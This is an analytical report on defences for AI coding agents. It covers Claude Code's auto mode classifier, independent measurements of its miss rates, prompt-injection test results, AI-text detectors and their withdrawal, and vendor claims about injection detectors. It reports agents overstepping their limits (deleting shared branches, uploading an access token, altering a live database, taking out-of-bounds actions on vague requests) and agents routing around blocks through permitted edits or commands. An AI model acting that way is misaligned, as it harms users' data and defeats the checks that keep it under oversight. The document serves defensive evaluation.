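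A setting acts as a boundary only for the operations it fully covers. In one trial, a list of allowed commands blocked an unauthorised program, but the agent then ran it by a route the list permitted. Path restriction in Claude Code may have had a similar gap. A written rule relies on the agent to follow it, so it is not a boundary. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026), a small test of three coding agents, a gate outside the agent blocked every forbidden request, whether or not the agents had a file of rules. With no gate and an unrelated file in place of the rules, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs.

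To compare the options, suppose that 100 attacks would succeed against an unprotected agent. Eighty need the network, and the other 20 misuse project files that the agent must be able to edit. A detector stops half of each kind, but only 10% once the attackers adapt to it.

| Defence | Attacks that succeed | After attackers adapt |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 50 | 90 |
| Two such detectors, with a correlation of 0.5 | about 38 | about 86 |
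| No network access | 20 | 20 |
| No network access, plus one detector | 10 | 18 |

In this example, replacing the boundary with the detector lets 30 more attacks succeed, or 70 more after the attackers adapt. Adding the detector behind the boundary stops 10 more attacks, or 2 more after the attackers adapt. The example assumes that the network block has no gaps and that attackers keep the same goals.

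A detector has less to do behind a boundary, and its errors matter less because an attacker who eventually gets past it can still reach only what the boundary allows. The operator may therefore be able to raise the threshold for an alarm, accepting a few more misses in return for fewer false alarms. The detector can also catch harmful actions that the boundary has to permit. An agent used to edit files must have permission to edit them, so separating harmful edits from good ones requires some judgement about each edit.

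### What a layered test should report

A test of several layers should report how many attacks each one catches that the others miss. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) gives figures that allow this calculation for two checks on a chatbot, one on the request and one on the answer. On one model, Meta's Llama Guard 4 detected 67.6% of jailbreaks from the request alone and 72.0% with both checks, so the check on the answer caught about 14% of the attacks that the first check had missed. With OpenAI's moderation service, adding the second check raised the rate only from 39.5% to 39.6%. Some of the attacks that the first check missed may have produced no harmful answer for the second to catch.

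Other layers contribute more. In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), a final check on the agent's response stopped about 60% of the attacks that had got past two earlier layers.

The order of the layers affects these figures, because an earlier layer gets credit for attacks that a later one would also have caught. Testers can check for this by removing each layer from the complete system in turn. *AgentVisor* (2026) describes such a test of an agent defence with three checks. Removing one check raised the success rate of direct injections to 39%, and removing another raised that of indirect injections to 13%. This method can also mislead, because if two layers catch the same attacks, removing either one alone makes no difference, although removing both would.

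Added false alarms should be counted separately, using the complete system, because layers can interact. Alotaibi and Ahmed also recommend running each test with no defence. Four of their seven safeguards passed almost every adversarial prompt on to the chatbot unchanged. The failures of pairs of these four therefore appeared almost perfectly correlated, but only because both safeguards were doing almost nothing.

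Finally, testers should run an adaptive attack on the complete system, state the attacker's access and budget, and repeat the attack from the beginning several times. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested whether pairs of safeguards failed together on Llama 2. The answer seemed clear after two runs, but a third overturned it.

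## A deployed detector with published error rates: Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode is a setting in Claude Code that combines two detectors, one for what the agent reads and one for what it does. The second approves or blocks the agent's actions, which used to be the user's job. Anthropic launched auto mode as an optional preview in March 2026 and published its error rates. In August it made auto mode the default on several plans, although outside researchers had by then measured a much higher miss rate on one kind of task.

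### How auto mode works

Claude Code originally asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic worried about approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users who wanted fewer interruptions could confine the agent to a sandbox, which took work to configure, or turn off the prompts, which left them with no protection.

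Anthropic had seen its own agents do more than users wanted while trying to help, which it calls overeager behaviour. Claude had misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a program) from a shared copy of the code. It had also uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and tried to change the structure of a live database.

The first detector in auto mode is a probe that scans whatever the agent's tools return, such as web pages, files and command output. If the content looks like a prompt injection, the model still receives it, but the probe adds a warning to treat it as suspect and keep to the user's request.

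The second detector is a classifier, a separate language model that checks an action before it runs. Like Anthropic's newer jailbreak classifiers, it works in two stages. The first stage outputs only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, the second stage reviews the same material and reasons before deciding.

At launch, the classifier received only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic left out the agent's own explanations so that the agent could not talk the classifier into approving an action. It also left out what the tools returned, so that hostile text on a web page could not reach the classifier. The classifier therefore sometimes lacked information it needed. If the agent cancelled "job abc123" and the user had never mentioned that job, the classifier could not tell whether the agent had looked up the ID or made it up.

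Many actions skip the classifier. Reading and searching files can't change anything, so Claude Code allows both without a check. It also allows edits to files inside the project folder, because the user can review them later with version control, software that records every change. Users can write rules that allow other actions, although auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to let the agent run any code. The classifier checks most of what remains, including other commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

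When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task, so a false alarm usually leads to only one extra attempt. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and asks the user. At launch, a session with no user present ended at that point. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a later documentation page, describes a looser rule for these sessions: the blocked action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working. An agent under an attacker's influence can therefore make more attempts in sessions that nobody is watching.

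### The error rates at launch

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions and reported the results for the first stage alone and for both stages together.

| Test | Number of actions | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on real overeager actions | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

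The second stage cut false alarms from about 850 to about 40 in 10,000, but it more than doubled the share of overeager actions that got through. It has much the same effect as raising a threshold.

The 17% miss rate, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage and to decide what the classifier should see, so the classifier may do worse on new cases. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused an action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder to catch.

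In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

In the launch article, Anthropic considered auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned off the prompts, but "arguably a regression" for people who carefully checked every action. It also said that auto mode was not "a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". The article is more useful than a general warning that the classifier can make mistakes, because it gives separate error rates for different kinds of harm and describes the typical miss, so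 users know to be careful when they give a vague instruction.

### When the user leaves something unsaid

Within weeks, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode independently in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They gave Claude Code 128 requests for routine work on computer systems. Each request had a clear aim but left open what the agent could touch or how much risk it could take. The researchers then used an answer key to check 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that the key ruled out (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

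Part of the problem was that 36.8% of all actions were edits inside the project folder, which skip the classifier. Agents could often get the same result by editing a file instead of running a command, and they tended to do so when the command they expected was unavailable. The miss rate was highest, at 92.9%, for tasks that involved clearing out old files. Ji and colleagues' percentages imply that about 142 of the 253 actions were out of bounds and about 51 of those never reached the classifier.

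The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it did judge, missing 70.3% of those that were out of bounds and blocking 31.9% of those that were allowed. It was about as likely to block an allowed action as an out-of-bounds one, so on these tasks a block gave no indication that anything was wrong.

Both the 81% and the 17% can be correct. The 17% is the classifier's miss rate, while the 81% also counts harmful edits that the classifier never saw. The two tests also used different kinds of cases, and Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to this. For example, a classifier that missed 10% of clear cases and 70% of ambiguous ones would have an overall miss rate of 17% if about one case in eight were ambiguous, 40% if half were, and 70% if all were. A user who gives precise instructions may then see a rate close to 17%, and one who gives vague instructions a rate closer to 70%.

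In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 tasks in November with a newer version of Claude Code and two rival agents. Claude Code's classifier missed 13 of 24 out-of-bounds actions (54%) and blocked 19 of 52 permitted ones (37%). The checker in OpenAI's Codex missed 93% and the one in Alibaba's Qwen Code missed 80%, so the weakness extends beyond Anthropic's product. Claude Code's 54% miss rate is lower than the 70.3% from April, but 24 actions are too few to show that the classifier had improved. When the researchers resubmitted the same 24 actions, it missed 10 in one run and 16 in another.

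Yang and colleagues then examined what a checker would have needed to know, and found that 132 of the 143 out-of-bounds actions across the three products broke only rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the tools' output. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key allows it to delete only the user's own files, but the user never mentions this limit.

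Adding one sentence to each request, stating whose files the agent could change and in which part of the system, made Claude Code's classifier much more accurate. On the same recorded actions, its misses fell from 16 of 24 to two, and its false alarm rate from 42% to 2%. When the agents started the tasks again with the added sentence, none of them proposed an out-of-bounds action.

A more capable classifier did not solve the problem. Replacing the usual model with Claude Opus 5.5 reduced misses from ten to one, but only because Opus refused every second-stage question and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On 224 permitted actions from another set of tasks, false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

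By Anthropic's own standard for auto mode, many of the misses in the two studies were real failures, although these results might suggest that the classifier was not to blame because it had never been given the rules. In its launch article, Anthropic says that whatever the agent chooses for itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one of the article's examples, a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name. Auto mode is supposed to block this because the job could belong to someone else. Deleting a colleague's files does the same harm even if the user's request was vague.

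Users can try to reduce these misses by writing down once what the agent may change, in the project's file of standing instructions for Claude, which the classifier now also reads. How much this would help is uncertain. Yang and colleagues took their sentences from the answer key, so the sentences were complete and correct, and they did not test the partial rules that a busy team would be more likely to write.

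### The evidence for making it the default

On August 14, auto mode became the starting mode for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) argues for comparing the classifier with users' actual behavior. By then, users were approving 97% of permission prompts, although they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

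A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests. People may also reject a plan because they prefer a different design, not because it is dangerous. Users' settings are more telling. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off, and nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many people had therefore already given up at least part of the manual review that auto mode would replace.

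Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor to work on a coding task with Claude Code. In each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it was measuring. Anthropic then compared their decisions with the classifier's decisions on the same commands. It reports most of the counts in the table, and the others follow by subtraction.

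| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier blocked 89%. By the earlier break-even calculation, auto mode would help users like them even if they stopped checking commands themselves.

Testers stopped only six of the commands that the classifier allowed. If their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16. Testers blocked 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, probably because both were less likely to block commands that looked less alarming. Because of this overlap, requiring approval from both would have raised the number of commands stopped only from 937 to 943, while adding an interruption for every request.

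The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but testers who clicked through prompts quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50, which would explain part of it.

The setting limits what the experiment can show about real work. The testers were not working on their own code and would lose nothing if something went wrong. Some may have reasoned, correctly, that a command could do no lasting damage in an environment built for a study. Developers might look more closely at a command that could delete their own work, though the settings they choose suggest that many would not. Anthropic also gives no false alarm rate for either side of the comparison, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have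 caught all 1,053 commands.

The study also tested the classifier on clearly dangerous commands, where it is likely to be strongest. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined at launch, the classifier had identified the danger but classified the action as authorised by the user. Users have an advantage in those cases because they know which files are theirs and what they meant by "clean up". Neither Ji's nor Yang's group tested human reviewers on the ambiguous tasks, so nobody knows whether users would do better than the classifier on them.

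The average does not apply to everyone either. By the same calculation, a careful developer who would have caught 95% of the dangerous commands would have to catch about 55% of those that auto mode misses to match her old record. That is difficult when she no longer sees approved actions before they run.

For its second comparison, Anthropic used real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

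This comparison avoids the artificial setting of the experiment but has other weaknesses. Users chose their own mode, so people with riskier work may have preferred to approve actions themselves. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. If the safety systems had flagged auto mode sessions three times as often as manual ones, serious harm would have been more common in auto mode overall, despite the lower percentage. Anthropic does not report how often the systems flagged sessions in each mode, or how many sessions it graded.

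In one test described in the article, Apollo Research, an outside AI safety company, looked for the classifier's weak points by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the user's environment, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Apollo had withheld from Anthropic, the strengthened classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught, so the improvement extended beyond the examples Anthropic had seen.

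### No successes in 720 injection attempts

Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test resistance to prompt injection. Trajectory Labs prepared 72 scenarios containing hidden instructions for an agent to do something irreversible, such as send away private data, and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. The success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol, in the equivalent mode of OpenAI's Codex, was 5.83%. OpenAI has since released a new version of that mode, which may perform differently.

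If all 720 runs for a model were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4% at the 95% confidence level. But the ten runs of each scenario resemble each other, and if only the 72 scenarios count as separate evidence, the upper limit is about 4%.

The test also provides little evidence about auto mode itself, because the newest Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks without it. With every check turned off, the average success rate against them was 0.09%, or about one attempt in 1,100. At that rate, fewer than one in 720 attempts would succeed on average, even if auto mode did nothing.

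The attacks were not adaptive either. Trajectory Labs had optimised them against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and used them unchanged on the newer ones. As Google found with Gemini, reusing attacks in this way can make a newer model look much safer than it is. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) describes an attack on auto mode that a security researcher reported later in August. It succeeded in 60% to 80% of a small number of runs. That does not contradict the zero, which came from attacks that were not adapted to their target.

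### Did the reliability statement keep pace?

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, introduced auto mode as an optional research preview for one type of plan. It recommended using auto mode in isolated environments and warned that the classifier might allow risky actions if the user's intent was ambiguous. The table compares what Anthropic told users in March with the August article and the documentation that followed.

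| | March 2026 | After the change of default |
|---|---|---|
| Who got auto mode | People who turned it on | Pro, Max and Team users who had not chosen another mode |
| Isolation | Recommended | Not needed, though it adds protection |
| Human review | Still needed for high-stakes infrastructure | Still recommended for high-stakes changes to live systems |
| Miss rates | 17% of real overeager actions, 5.7% of synthetic leaks | 11% of clearly dangerous commands, 7% of synthetic attacks |
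| False alarm rate | 0.4% | No new figure |

Anthropic has hardly changed its advice on human review. It warns in the documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and does not replace review of sensitive operations. But its advice on isolation has become weaker. It now lists the isolation needed for hands-off work in auto mode as "None" and describes a sandbox as an additional defence. Given what the August attack did to auto mode, this is hard to justify for anyone whose agent reads web pages written by strangers and can also reach valuable data.

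The 17% miss rate applies to an earlier version of auto mode. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch and now normally runs on Sonnet 5. Anthropic has also added many kinds of action to the list that it blocks by default and relaxed at least one rule, so the agent can now push changes to a project's main branch without approval. Anthropic said in March that it would keep expanding its set of real overeager actions, but the August article gives no new miss rate for them. The article's 11% comes from an easier kind of case, so it does not show that the classifier has improved.

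Users are also less likely to come across the figures. Someone who turned on a research preview in March chose to use it and may have read about it first. The first time auto mode starts by default, Claude Code shows a notice that links to documentation containing the general warning but no error rates. Readers have to follow another link to find the 17% figure. In the experiments on reliability statements, general warnings had weak and mixed effects on behaviour even when people saw them beside every answer.

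The change of default also affected people whom Anthropic had advised to be cautious. Manual approval had been the built-in setting, so developers who carefully reviewed every action may never have chosen it explicitly. If they hadn't, their new sessions now start in auto mode, which Anthropic had called arguably a regression for such developers. Users who had set another mode kept it, and Claude Code asked them once whether they wanted to switch.

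In Anthropic's defence, a default has to suit the typical user, and there is strong evidence that typical users catch little. Even if users' true catch rate is three times the testers' 13.6%, the classifier caught more than twice as many clearly dangerous commands as they would have. Keeping manual approval would also have pushed more people to turn off the checks altogether, since the share of users with rules that bypass some prompts was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic does not hide the remaining risk and has never described auto mode as a guarantee. Consistent with this, when the researcher reported his attack, Anthropic replied that auto mode was working as designed, according to Constantin.

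Simon Willison, a software developer who often writes about prompt injection, discusses auto mode in a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026). He agrees that approval fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval. But he points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of the injection results. He also quotes Cat Wu of Anthropic, who had said at a conference that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". That would have given the audience a very different idea of auto mode from the one in its documentation.

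Willison would rather have a security boundary, with agents running without access to data or tools that could do harm. Claude Code's deny rules partly provide one. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains that a deny rule blocks a matching action before the classifier sees it, and that neither the classifier nor the user's instructions can override it. A limit that the user only states in conversation is less secure, because it can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long session to save space. Anthropic recommends deny rules for actions that must never run, but somebody has to write them, and people who never changed the default mode are probably the least likely to do so.

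Making auto mode the default was therefore reasonable for people who had been approving nearly every action, but much harder to defend for careful reviewers and for agents with access to important systems. To judge the default, users would need the current false alarm rate and the current miss rate on real overeager actions, with separate miss rates for clear and ambiguous requests. The need for these figures grew in October, when Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps. The error rates it had published in August applied only to Claude Code.

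## How published detectors state their limits, and what users did with them

Anthropic published auto mode's error rates and then made the product available to more people. Three years earlier, OpenAI had published much worse rates for a detector of AI-written text, which it withdrew in less than six months. Although these detectors look for cheating rather than attacks on a system, they provide useful evidence of how people use a detector they have reason to doubt, because universities have used them since 2023 and some have reported what happened.

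### OpenAI's "not fully reliable" classifier

OpenAI released its classifier on 31 January 2023 and called it "not fully reliable" in the accompanying post, *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text*. In a test on difficult English texts, the classifier flagged 26% of the AI-written texts and 9% of the human-written ones. OpenAI advised against using it as "a primary decision-making tool" and warned that it was very unreliable on texts shorter than 1,000 characters and did much worse in languages other than English. On texts unlike its training data, its predictions were sometimes extremely confident but wrong.

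For a teacher, the tool was less useful than these rates may suggest. Suppose she checked 1,000 essays, 100 of them AI-written. The classifier would flag 26 of those and 81 of the other 900, so about three-quarters of the flags would be wrong. Of the 893 unflagged essays, 74 (8.3%) would be AI-written, compared with 10% of all the essays, so she would learn almost nothing from the absence of a flag. If half of the essays were AI-written, about 74% of the flags would be correct.

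OpenAI published its detector's hit rate and false alarm rate, but left users to calculate how likely a flagged text was to be AI-written for any given base rate. People in experiments have found such rates hard to use. OpenAI also did not say how many texts it had tested or whether some writers were more likely than others to set off a false alarm.

On 20 July 2023, OpenAI added a notice that the classifier was no longer available "due to its low rate of accuracy", but gave no new figures. The Decoder's *OpenAI discontinues its AI text detector due to lack of accuracy* points out that the company had known about the problem all along, and suggests it may have released the tool to demonstrate that such detectors don't work. OpenAI had said in January that it wanted feedback on whether imperfect tools like this one were useful, but the withdrawal notice does not describe that feedback. OpenAI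 also had not set a level of accuracy below which it would withdraw the tool, so a school that adopted it in February could not have predicted that it would be gone by the summer.

### What universities did with a similar detector

Turnitin, whose software many universities already used to find plagiarism, added an AI detector in April 2023. It gave instructors a score for how likely it was that a student's work contained AI-written passages. Students could not see the score, according to Oregon State University's *Turnitin AI Detection Disabled* (2023). Oregon State tested the detector for several months and switched it off that September. By then, Vanderbilt, Michigan State, Northwestern and the University of Texas at Austin had also stopped using it, according to DailyAI's *US colleges discourage use of Turnitin’s AI detection feature* (2023). The University of Alabama's *Known Issue*,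 a notice to staff, gave the further reason that the detector checked only for text from an older version of ChatGPT and had gone out of date very quickly.

Washington State University kept the detector longer and has published more about the results. It ended its contract in February 2026, and the vice provost explained why in a memo to instructors, *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors* (Davis, 2026). Turnitin's software analysed 148,547 pieces of work there in autumn 2024. Turnitin puts its false alarm rate at 1% to 2%, which others dispute, and Davis calculates that even 1% would have meant almost 1,485 false alarms.

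That estimate is slightly too high for a 1% rate because it treats all the work as human-written. If 10% were AI-written, there would have been about 1,337 false alarms. If the detector also flagged half of the AI-written work, 85% of its flags would have been correct. That is far better than OpenAI's classifier could have achieved, but an instructor who acted on every flag would still have made a false accusation 15% of the time.

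The false alarm rate can also be much higher for some students than the average. Davis notes that other studies found more false alarms than Turnitin reports, especially among neurodivergent students and those with English as a second language. An overall rate of 1% could mean 0.1% for nine-tenths of students and about 9% for the rest.

According to the memo, 33% of the university hearing boards' cases about improper use of AI between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the only evidence was a detector's result. University policy did not allow a case to rest on a detector alone. Davis describes this as an existing policy, though he does not say when it began. If it applied throughout the period, instructors broke it in bringing a third of these cases.

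The figure does not show what share of instructors misused the detector. Davis does not say how many cases there were, and a finding of "not responsible" does not prove that a student wrote the work. Hearing boards also would not have seen cases where an instructor looked further after a flag and found nothing, and some accused students may have accepted a penalty without a hearing. But a rule against relying on the detector alone did not prevent many instructors from doing so.

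Other instructors used the detector much as OpenAI had recommended using its own. In WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* (2026), a reply sent two days after the memo, faculty representatives described colleagues who took a flag as a reason to compare the work with the student's earlier writing. The representatives objected that the university had based much of its decision on misuse it already prohibited. Cancelling the contract also took the detector away from people who were using it carefully.

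The careful instructors lost a signal that may have had some value, and their own judgement is no substitute for proof. Davis cites research in which even experts at recognising AI-written text had false alarm rates of 4% or more. But the university could not know whether a flag would reach a careful instructor, and the hearing boards reported growing distress and anger among students over false accusations. Students could not see their scores, so they could not explain a flagged passage before an instructor raised it.

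### The position in 2026

Universities are still abandoning these detectors. Davis lists six other American research universities that have banned the use of Turnitin's detector in misconduct cases, including Berkeley and the University of Washington. Daily Maverick's opinion piece *Turning off AI detection software is the right call for SA universities* (2025) welcomed a similar decision by the University of Cape Town. Capilano University in Canada gave up all of Turnitin's software at the end of April. Its *Turnitin access ends April 30th* (2026) gives reasons including cost, privacy, equity and doubts about how well the product works now that students have generative AI.

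These announcements do not show that most universities have stopped using detectors, because a university usually has to tell its staff when it switches one off but has nothing to announce if it keeps it. *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students’ work to train AI*, in Times Higher Education, reports that Turnitin has agreements with thousands of universities for plagiarism and AI detection, though some of them may use only the plagiarism software, as Washington State now does. In April, Lagonsin (2026) reported in *Turnitin sees shift from AI detection to classroom use* that Turnitin itself has found that institutions are moving away from relying on AI detection alone.

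Nearly all of the universities' complaints concern false alarms, since wrongly accused students have good reason to protest and those whose AI-written essays pass have good reason to keep quiet. The universities' experience is therefore good evidence of how people misuse a flag, but it provides little evidence about whether instructors read unflagged essays less carefully. For users of injection scanners, misses may be the bigger problem, because a false alarm often wastes only a few minutes while a miss can expose their data.

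### Workado's 98% claim

OpenAI's users had figures on the tool's weakness, but Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, advertised its detector as 98.3% accurate. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against false advertising, took up the case in 2025.

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado had not built, trained or tested the model inside its product. Students in Norway had developed it for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it on research-paper summaries, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado sold it mainly for checking marketing copy, and for part of the time charged $49 a month. It advertised the model as trained on blog posts and Wikipedia, and claimed it could also recognise text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4.

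The 98.3% was a real test result, but only for academic text. When the students tested the model on non-academic text, some written by humans and some by AI, the best accuracy they got was 74.5%. Its error rate on the kind of text that Workado's customers submitted was therefore 25.5%, about 15 times the 1.7% that the advertisement implied. The model correctly identified only 53.2% of the AI-written text of this kind.

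The FTC's April 2025 press release confused these two figures. It gave 53% as the detector's accuracy on general text and said that it "did no better than a coin toss", but 53% was the hit rate, the share of AI-written texts that the detector caught. The complaint makes the coin-toss comparison only for people who want to know whether AI-written text would be detected. If both of the students' figures came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model wrongly flagged only about 4% of the human texts, while a coin toss would have flagged half. The FTC's case against the 98% claim is still sound.

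The FTC's *Decision and Order* became final in August 2025, after a 3–0 vote. Workado neither admitted nor denied the charges. For 20 years, it may make claims about how well its detectors work only if they are not misleading and it has competent and reliable evidence for them. It must keep records of its test data, including the mix of human and AI texts, the steps it took to keep training and test data separate, and its reasons for thinking the data suit the product's expected use. It must also email its subscribers about the settlement. The order imposes no fine, but the FTC can seek a civil penalty of up to $53,088 for each violation of a final order.

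A buyer would want to read most of those records, but Workado does not have to publish them. Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing, and one also asked it to make Workado disclose the detector's effectiveness on its website. The FTC declined both requests because it considered the ban on unsupported claims sufficient. The FTC's earlier summary of the proposed order, *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), described a duty to post a statement of the evidence behind any claim. The final order mentions a provision with that title but does not contain one.

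Workado can therefore comply with the FTC's order by making no claim about accuracy, because the order bars unsupported figures but does not require the company to publish a true one. The FTC's general approach to AI companies may also be softening. Inside Privacy's *FTC sets aside Rytr final order* reports that in December 2025 the agency set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, a maker of AI writing tools. The White House had told the FTC to review all its orders for any that unduly burdened AI innovation. The FTC decided that Rytr's alleged conduct had not broken the law. Workado's case is different because it involved a specific accuracy figure without evidence behind it.

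### How makers describe injection detectors

Some makers of injection detectors are open about the tools' limits. Invariant Labs makes software that lets developers write rules for what an AI agent may do, and one of its functions checks text for injections. The company warns in *Advanced Guardrails* that "classifier-based detection is only a heuristic" and tells developers to restrict the agent's tools and the flow of data as well. For example, a rule can stop an agent from emailing anyone outside the organization, whether or not the detector flagged a message in the inbox.

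Invariant Labs' documentation originally said that its function detects injections. An edit called *added disclaimer* changed this to say that the function attempts to detect them, and identified the classifier behind it as a model from another company, Protect AI. Outsiders have tested Protect AI's detectors. In adaptive tests by Nasr and colleagues, attacks succeeded in 90% of scenarios with one of these detectors in place. Invariant Labs gives no error rates of its own, so a developer would have to know which classifier the function uses and look for test results elsewhere.

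OpenRouter, a service that forwards developers' requests to many companies' models, offers a free scanner that checks each request against a list of patterns. OpenRouter calls it "a filter, not a security boundary" and advises developers to keep permissions and human approval at the point where an agent's tools run. It also names parts of a request that the scanner does not inspect, such as images and files, and says that there are others. Developers can therefore learn that the scanner sometimes raises no flag because it did not check the relevant content.

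OpenRouter publishes no error rates either. It suggests that developers first run the scanner in a mode that records matches without blocking anything, which it says is useful for measuring the rate of true positives. By reviewing the matches, a developer can find out what share of flags are correct and how much traffic the scanner would block, but not what share of attacks it misses, because an attack that matches no pattern leaves no record.

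OpenAI's documentation for its injection judge gives detailed results for six models on its synthetic conversations, but it has no section on limitations and no results against an attacker who adapts. The choice of model made a large difference. At a 1% false alarm rate, five of the models caught at least 98.6% of the bad conversations, while the smallest, GPT-4.1 nano, caught none. To catch 95% with GPT-4.1 nano, a developer would have to accept false alarms on about 42% of the good conversations.

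Even a developer who uses the default model can't be sure which error rate applies. The sample settings flag anything with a confidence score of at least 0.7, but the published hit rate was measured at the threshold that gave 1% false alarms in the test. OpenAI does not say whether that threshold was also 0.7.

Meta gives the fullest account of the four. Its model card, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, describes the purpose and test results of two sizes of detector. In English, at a 1% false alarm rate, the larger caught 97.5% of attacks, the smaller 88.7%, and the first version of Prompt Guard 21.2%. Meta tested them on a private collection of texts, separate from its training data, but does not give the collection's size. For other languages, Meta reports only a general measure of how well the detectors rank attacks above harmless texts, and no hit rate.

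The card also defines an attack narrowly, so the new detectors flag a text only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not it is harmful or likely to work. Meta dropped a broader category for injections because it found the category too broad to be useful. The narrow definition probably makes the hit rate higher and the false alarm rate lower than they would be for injections of every kind. A developer who read only the 97.5% figure could easily assume that it covered subtler attacks.

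Meta warns that attackers may develop ways to bypass the detectors, but gives no figure for how often they succeed. The 97.5% figure describes single texts from a fixed collection. A customer would need to compare it with the results of Nasr and colleagues, whose adaptive program succeeded against the later version of PromptGuard in 94% of scenarios.

| Detector | Error rates | Test data | Result under adaptive attack | Meaning of silence |
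|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant Labs | None | None | None | Not explained, though developers are told to add other controls |
| OpenRouter | None | None, but developers can log matches | None | Partly explained by a list of what it does not scan |
| OpenAI's judge | Given for six models | 1,000 synthetic conversations, half bad | None | Not explained |
| Meta's Prompt Guard 2 | Given for both sizes | Private collection of unstated size, plus simulated agent tasks | Named as a weakness, no figure | Partly explained by a narrow definition of attack |

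The two makers with the plainest warnings publish no error rates, and none of the four reports how its detector performs under adaptive attack or its predictive value at a realistic base rate. Anthropic's launch article for auto mode came closer to full disclosure, giving a clear warning and separate miss rates for different kinds of harm.

Other companies use more confident language. In *Prompt injection model*, Comet describes its detector as "accurate enough to trust in the blocking path". Superagent promises in *Guardrails* that "unsafe prompts and tool calls are blocked before they run", which, read literally, would mean a hit rate of 100%.

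People may keep using a detector after its developer publishes a bad figure for it. In *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, Meta tells developers to move from the first Prompt Guard to the second. But in September 2026, the page for the old version, *Prompt Guard 86M*, still listed about 4.5 million downloads. Automated systems may download the same file many times, so this isn't a count of users. It does suggest that some systems still depend on a detector that caught about one attack in five on Meta's own test. Their operators may never have seen the newer card, and their software won't alert them to it.

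### The British advice on products that "stop" injections

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), advised buyers to "beware" any product whose maker claims it can "stop" prompt injection. He recommended looking for makers who understand how their products reduce the risk.

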